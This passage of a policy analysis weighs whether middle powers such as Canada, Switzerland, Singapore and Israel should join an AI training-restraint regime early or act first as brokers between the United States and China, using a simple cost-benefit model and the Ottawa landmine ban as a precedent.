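National AI programmes would also suffer. The larger version of Switzerland's Apertus has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which puts its training at about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The Swiss could keep running Apertus, but training a successor of the same size would take about six times the limit. Adapting an existing 32-billion-parameter model with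 100 billion tokens, roughly the scale of Singapore's SEA-LION, takes about 2 × 10²² operations. Singapore could still do that, but only with permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector. Canada's Cohere would probably have to stop training large new models.

Israel would have a different problem. Unlike the Council of Europe's AI convention, which Israel signed, the draft's training limits do not exempt national defence.

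The draft also offers little reward for joining early. MIRI expects smaller countries to hesitate because they have less intelligence capacity and monitoring non-members takes substantial resources. It wants the founders, including the United States and China, to do most of the monitoring in the first years, when there are more non-members to watch, so that small countries can join later with a lighter burden. This is a sensible way to attract small countries, but it also gives them a reason to wait.

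### Could middle powers bind themselves first?

A proposal that eva b posted on the forum LessWrong would instead have middle powers sign a binding treaty without waiting for either superpower. They would then use trade to press both superpowers to accept inspections like those in MIRI's draft.

Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of outsiders' AI services. If a country continued dangerous AI research outside the inspection system, members would escalate together, from tighter export controls to sanctions and then complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they would treat the research as an imminent attack and claim a right of self-defence. Acting together matters because the target would otherwise single out the weakest member.

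The treaty would take effect only when its signatories had at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population. Canada, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland together have about 4 percent of world GDP and under 1 percent of the population. Adding the EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea would bring the group to roughly 30 percent of GDP but only 9 percent of the population. To reach 20 percent, the group would still need India, or several countries the size of Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria. Population looks like the harder condition to meet, because India stayed out of the September call for control of frontier AI, and Indonesia and Brazil have joined China's WAICO.

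Such a coalition would have some leverage if the Netherlands and South Korea used their hold on the chip supply chain. But countries that depend on the United States for protection would have to threaten it with an embargo. The proposal also depends on speed, because a superpower that believed superintelligence was close and would bring total victory might accept even complete isolation for a few years.

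NUS Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* also starts from the premise that neither superpower will put safety first. It proposes that middle powers, including Canada, build safety frameworks and work closely with Silicon Valley. This plan is gentler and probably easier for an American ally to support.

### Guterres's deadline and direct talks

On 23 November 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks in a speech in Barbados, which had hosted an AI safety summit with the UN. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that he wanted the framework to include common approaches to testing, basic transparency, and independent oversight of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he gave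 governments a year to develop it.

The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). None of this would cap or pause training, so the framework would be a restraint regime only if governments added limits later. A year is also very little time for the UN, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to take up the deadline.

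A small state would risk little by joining such a framework, and might get something it wants. Barbados' prime minister, Mia Mottley, said at the summit that a government should be able to cut off a foreign company's models in an emergency, and that this had "to be a condition of the sale". In June 2026 Washington could switch off other countries' models, and Mottley was asking for the buyer to have that power too. In a video message, President Macron went further, arguing that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call to get access to markets. That would work much better for the EU than for Barbados, unless small countries applied the same condition together.

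The United States and China have meanwhile started talking. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two leaders agreed on the channel in September. The White House expected the dialogue to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. At their Shenzhen meeting that month, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should make the major decisions about military uses of AI. Neither side explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

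These steps resemble the start of the path MIRI sketches, which begins with joint declarations and secure channels, moves to joint tests of inspection methods, and then reaches limits on training that other countries join later. They also leave less for a broker to do, except perhaps in testing or inspection.

### Should allies help the United States win instead?

Forethought, a research group in Oxford, gives nearly the opposite advice. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence and thinks other democracies should help the United States beat China to it. In return, it thinks those democracies should insist on the same commercial access to frontier models as American firms and comparable access for their armed forces.

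Small states could make themselves hard to abandon by hosting American data centres, investing in AI companies and using so much American AI that cutting them off would hurt the sellers. They should also build a relationship with China, so that Washington believes they might take their chips and diplomatic support elsewhere. The United Arab Emirates became the first foreign partner in the American Stargate data centre programme through its bargain with Washington, and Chatham House calls the country "a valued partner, not a vassal state".

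*Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development*, an earlier paper by the group behind the middle-power treaty, calls this strategy the "Vassal's Wager". An ally wins the wager only if its patron develops superintelligence first, keeps control of it and avoids a major war on the way. For illustration, if each had a 70 percent chance, all three would happen about a third of the time. Even if all three happened, the ally would have no recourse if the patron broke its promises, because nobody could resist a country with superintelligence.

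*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains why the timing of such promises matters. As long as nobody knows who will win, the United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of future power to a 20 percent chance of all of it, so they could agree to share. Once one of them had won, it would have no reason to keep sharing. A promise to a small ally has the same weakness unless something other than goodwill enforces it.

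Forethought recognises the problem and suggests two ways to enforce the bargain. Allies could demand kill switches on American data centres, or the United States could build a superintelligence that refused to attack other countries. It concedes that this refusal would be fully binding only if the United States permanently handed military and political power to AI, which Americans might well consider insane.

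Scher and colleagues mention a variant of the kill switch that could involve small states directly. Members of a restraint regime could move key AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner quit the agreement. Switzerland, which might seem a natural host, would then be holding American and Chinese property hostage, and whichever power decided to break out would have a strong motive to seize the site or disable its defences first.

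Much of this dispute depends on how decisive AI will be. If progress levels off, the patron will still need foreign customers, factories and minerals, so its allies can punish it for breaking a promise. They lose that ability if one country gains an overwhelming lead. The advantage of restraint is that it is meant to prevent such a lead, so members keep some ability to punish each other.

Forethought's advice is also aimed at countries such as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which could seriously damage the American AI industry by withholding supplies. It suits Canada, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland less well because they could do much less damage, and nobody in Washington would believe an Israeli threat to switch to China after what happened over the Phalcon radar. Forethought would still want middle powers to demand a pause if the United States were on course for total dominance, although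 it thinks Washington might refuse.

### A simple model of the timing

A state that expects a restraint regime can join early, or try to broker first and join later. Suppose the regime has a chance p of forming without the state's help. The state raises that chance by d if it joins early and by e if it brokers. If the regime forms, an early joiner gains E and a broker gains L. An early joiner also suffers retaliation C from its patron, whether or not the regime forms.

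Early joining is then worth (p + d)E − C, and brokering is worth (p + e)L.

All the numbers here are invented. Let d be 0.01 and e be 0.03, since a good broker might help more than one extra signature would. Let E be 10 and L be 6, assuming early members help write the rules and get better terms. The table shows how the result changes with p and C.

| Situation | p | C | Early joining | Brokering |
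|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state acts alone | 0.1 | 1.5 | −0.4 | 0.78 |
| A regime becomes likelier | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.98 |
| The patron retaliates less | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.78 |
| A coalition brings both changes | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 1.98 |

A state does better to join early if it has a coalition behind it and to broker first if it acts alone. In this example, retaliation (C) matters more than the likelihood of a regime (p). Tripling p alone does not make joining the better choice, but cutting C does, by a small margin.

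Under the formulas, joining early is better than brokering first when the probability p is greater than (C + eL − dE) / (E − L). This threshold is about 40 percent when C is 1.5 and about 10 percent when C is 0.3.

The early joiner does badly when acting alone mainly because it incurs C for certain and gains E only if the regime forms. A conditional promise would help. If the patron retaliated only once the regime existed, joining would be worth 0.11 × (10 − 1.5), or about 0.94, more than brokering even at a 10 percent chance. The middle-power treaty's 20 percent thresholds are meant to spare members most of the burden in this way until they have enough partners. But a patron can retaliate against a signature as easily as against a treaty in force, and would probably prefer to act early.

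The gap between E and L matters just as much. MIRI's draft would give early members few privileges that later members lack. If E were only 7, joining would need a 41 percent chance of success even with C at 0.3. Anyone who wants small states to commit early should therefore offer them something latecomers can't have, such as seats on the governing council.

### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out the option of doing nothing. A state that waited and joined later on the broker's terms would get pL, or 0.6 when p is 0.1. Brokering adds only 0.18 to that, so most of its apparent advantage over early joining comes from delay, and a government could merely delay while calling its policy brokering.

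It also treats each state's choice as independent of the others'. If every small state waited for a coalition to form, no coalition would form. Governments could avoid this by announcing together that each would join if enough others did.

The gains in the example are also small, whereas supporters of a restraint regime think it might prevent a catastrophe. Suppose that safety is worth another 100 to each state, including late joiners. In the coalition case, joining is then worth 33.8 and brokering 34.98, so brokering becomes the better choice. The early joiner's better terms now hardly matter, and the choice depends mostly on whether the state can do more to bring a regime about as a member or as a broker. A government that takes the catastrophic risks seriously should focus on estimating d and e, which are also the hardest numbers to know.

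Delay might make an agreement too hard to check, a risk not included in the formulas. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year to a third of the previous year's amount. If so, after two years of mediation, inspectors would need to track clusters of about two chips, rather than 16, to get the same assurance.

Finally, a patron might punish a broker just as it might punish an early joiner. A broker could also help to create a bad agreement, which the two superpowers then used mainly to keep everyone else behind.

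### Canada led the landmine ban and joined it

A state can sometimes both join a regime early and broker it. In October 1996 Canada hosted a conference in Ottawa for governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines. Negotiations under the UN convention on conventional weapons had produced only weak limits that May, partly because decisions required consensus. At the end of the conference, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised most delegates by inviting them back to sign a complete ban by the end of 1997, although no treaty had been negotiated.

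Austria wrote the first drafts, and like-minded governments discussed them at meetings in several European capitals. Countries had to endorse the aim of a total ban before they could take full part in the final negotiations in Oslo. The conference could adopt a text by a two-thirds vote, so no single power could block it.

The United States came to Oslo asking for an exception for its mines in Korea and a nine-year delay, among other changes. Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, tried by telephone to find a compromise with President Clinton. The other governments would not weaken the ban enough, and the United States pulled out. In December, 122 countries signed the ban in Ottawa. Canada signed first and ratified it the same day.

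Canada had hosted, organised, tried to mediate with its own patron and joined at the first opportunity. Committing early made its leadership more convincing, because it was asking others to accept a rule it had already accepted. Canada also did far more for the treaty than an ordinary signatory could, so its d was much higher than the model's 0.01. Washington did not seriously punish Canada, so C was close to zero.

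But Canada did not broker an agreement between rival powers, and its one attempt to bring in a great power failed. Although the ban was useful anyway, a treaty on frontier AI would not be useful without the two main developers unless its members could put real pressure on them.

Whether a state can both join and broker depends on the agreement. It could sign Guterres's framework and keep hosting talks, since the United States and China could both belong and it would involve no threats. Under MIRI's draft, a small state could help test inspection methods before the treaty existed and then join. The middle-power treaty would force a choice, because a country that had promised to join an embargo against the United States or China could hardly carry messages between them or inspect their laboratories.

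### Which option suits each country?

The table applies the model to the four countries, with E set to 10 and L to 6 for each. The other figures are guesses based on each country's record. The last column shows how likely a regime must be for joining early to be better than brokering first.

| | d (joining) | e (brokering) | C (retaliation) | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 19% |
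| Switzerland | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.0 | 27% |
| Singapore | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.5 | 41% |
| Israel | 0.005 | 0 | 3.0 | 74% |

No government is negotiating binding limits yet, so a 10 percent chance seems generous, and under the formula all four countries should hold back for now. They differ in what should make them reconsider.

Canada should be the first to commit, since it is better placed to lead a coalition than to mediate. It should join once a credible coalition appears, and it could help create one. A specific American threat would reverse this recommendation. If Washington made dropping the treaty a condition of a trade deal and C rose to 2, Canada would need a 44 percent chance of success to justify committing first.

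Switzerland's best course is to broker at least until the Geneva summit in June 2027, since signing a treaty aimed at either power would endanger the summit. If the EU joined a regime, joining early could become the better choice, because the regime would be more likely to form and Switzerland would have some protection against American tariffs. A low ceiling on training would make joining less attractive. If losing the right to train a new Apertus cut E to 8, Switzerland would need a 55 percent chance to justify joining early.

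The terms favour brokering most clearly for Singapore, which both powers trust more than they trust most countries. But Singapore's choice depends more on American chips than on its skill at mediation. If the new US–China dialogue left it nothing to broker and e fell to zero, joining would still need a 35 percent chance. If Washington promised not to punish early members and C fell to 0.3, Singapore would need only 11 percent. It might also have to act quickly if the two powers agreed on a regime and reserved chips for members.

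For Israel, neither option is attractive. It has little chance of acting as a broker, so its alternative to joining in the model is effectively to wait for the United States. If the United States joined first, staying out might annoy it more than signing would, and C would become a reward. That still might not be enough to persuade Israel, which has never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty even though the United States helped to create it.
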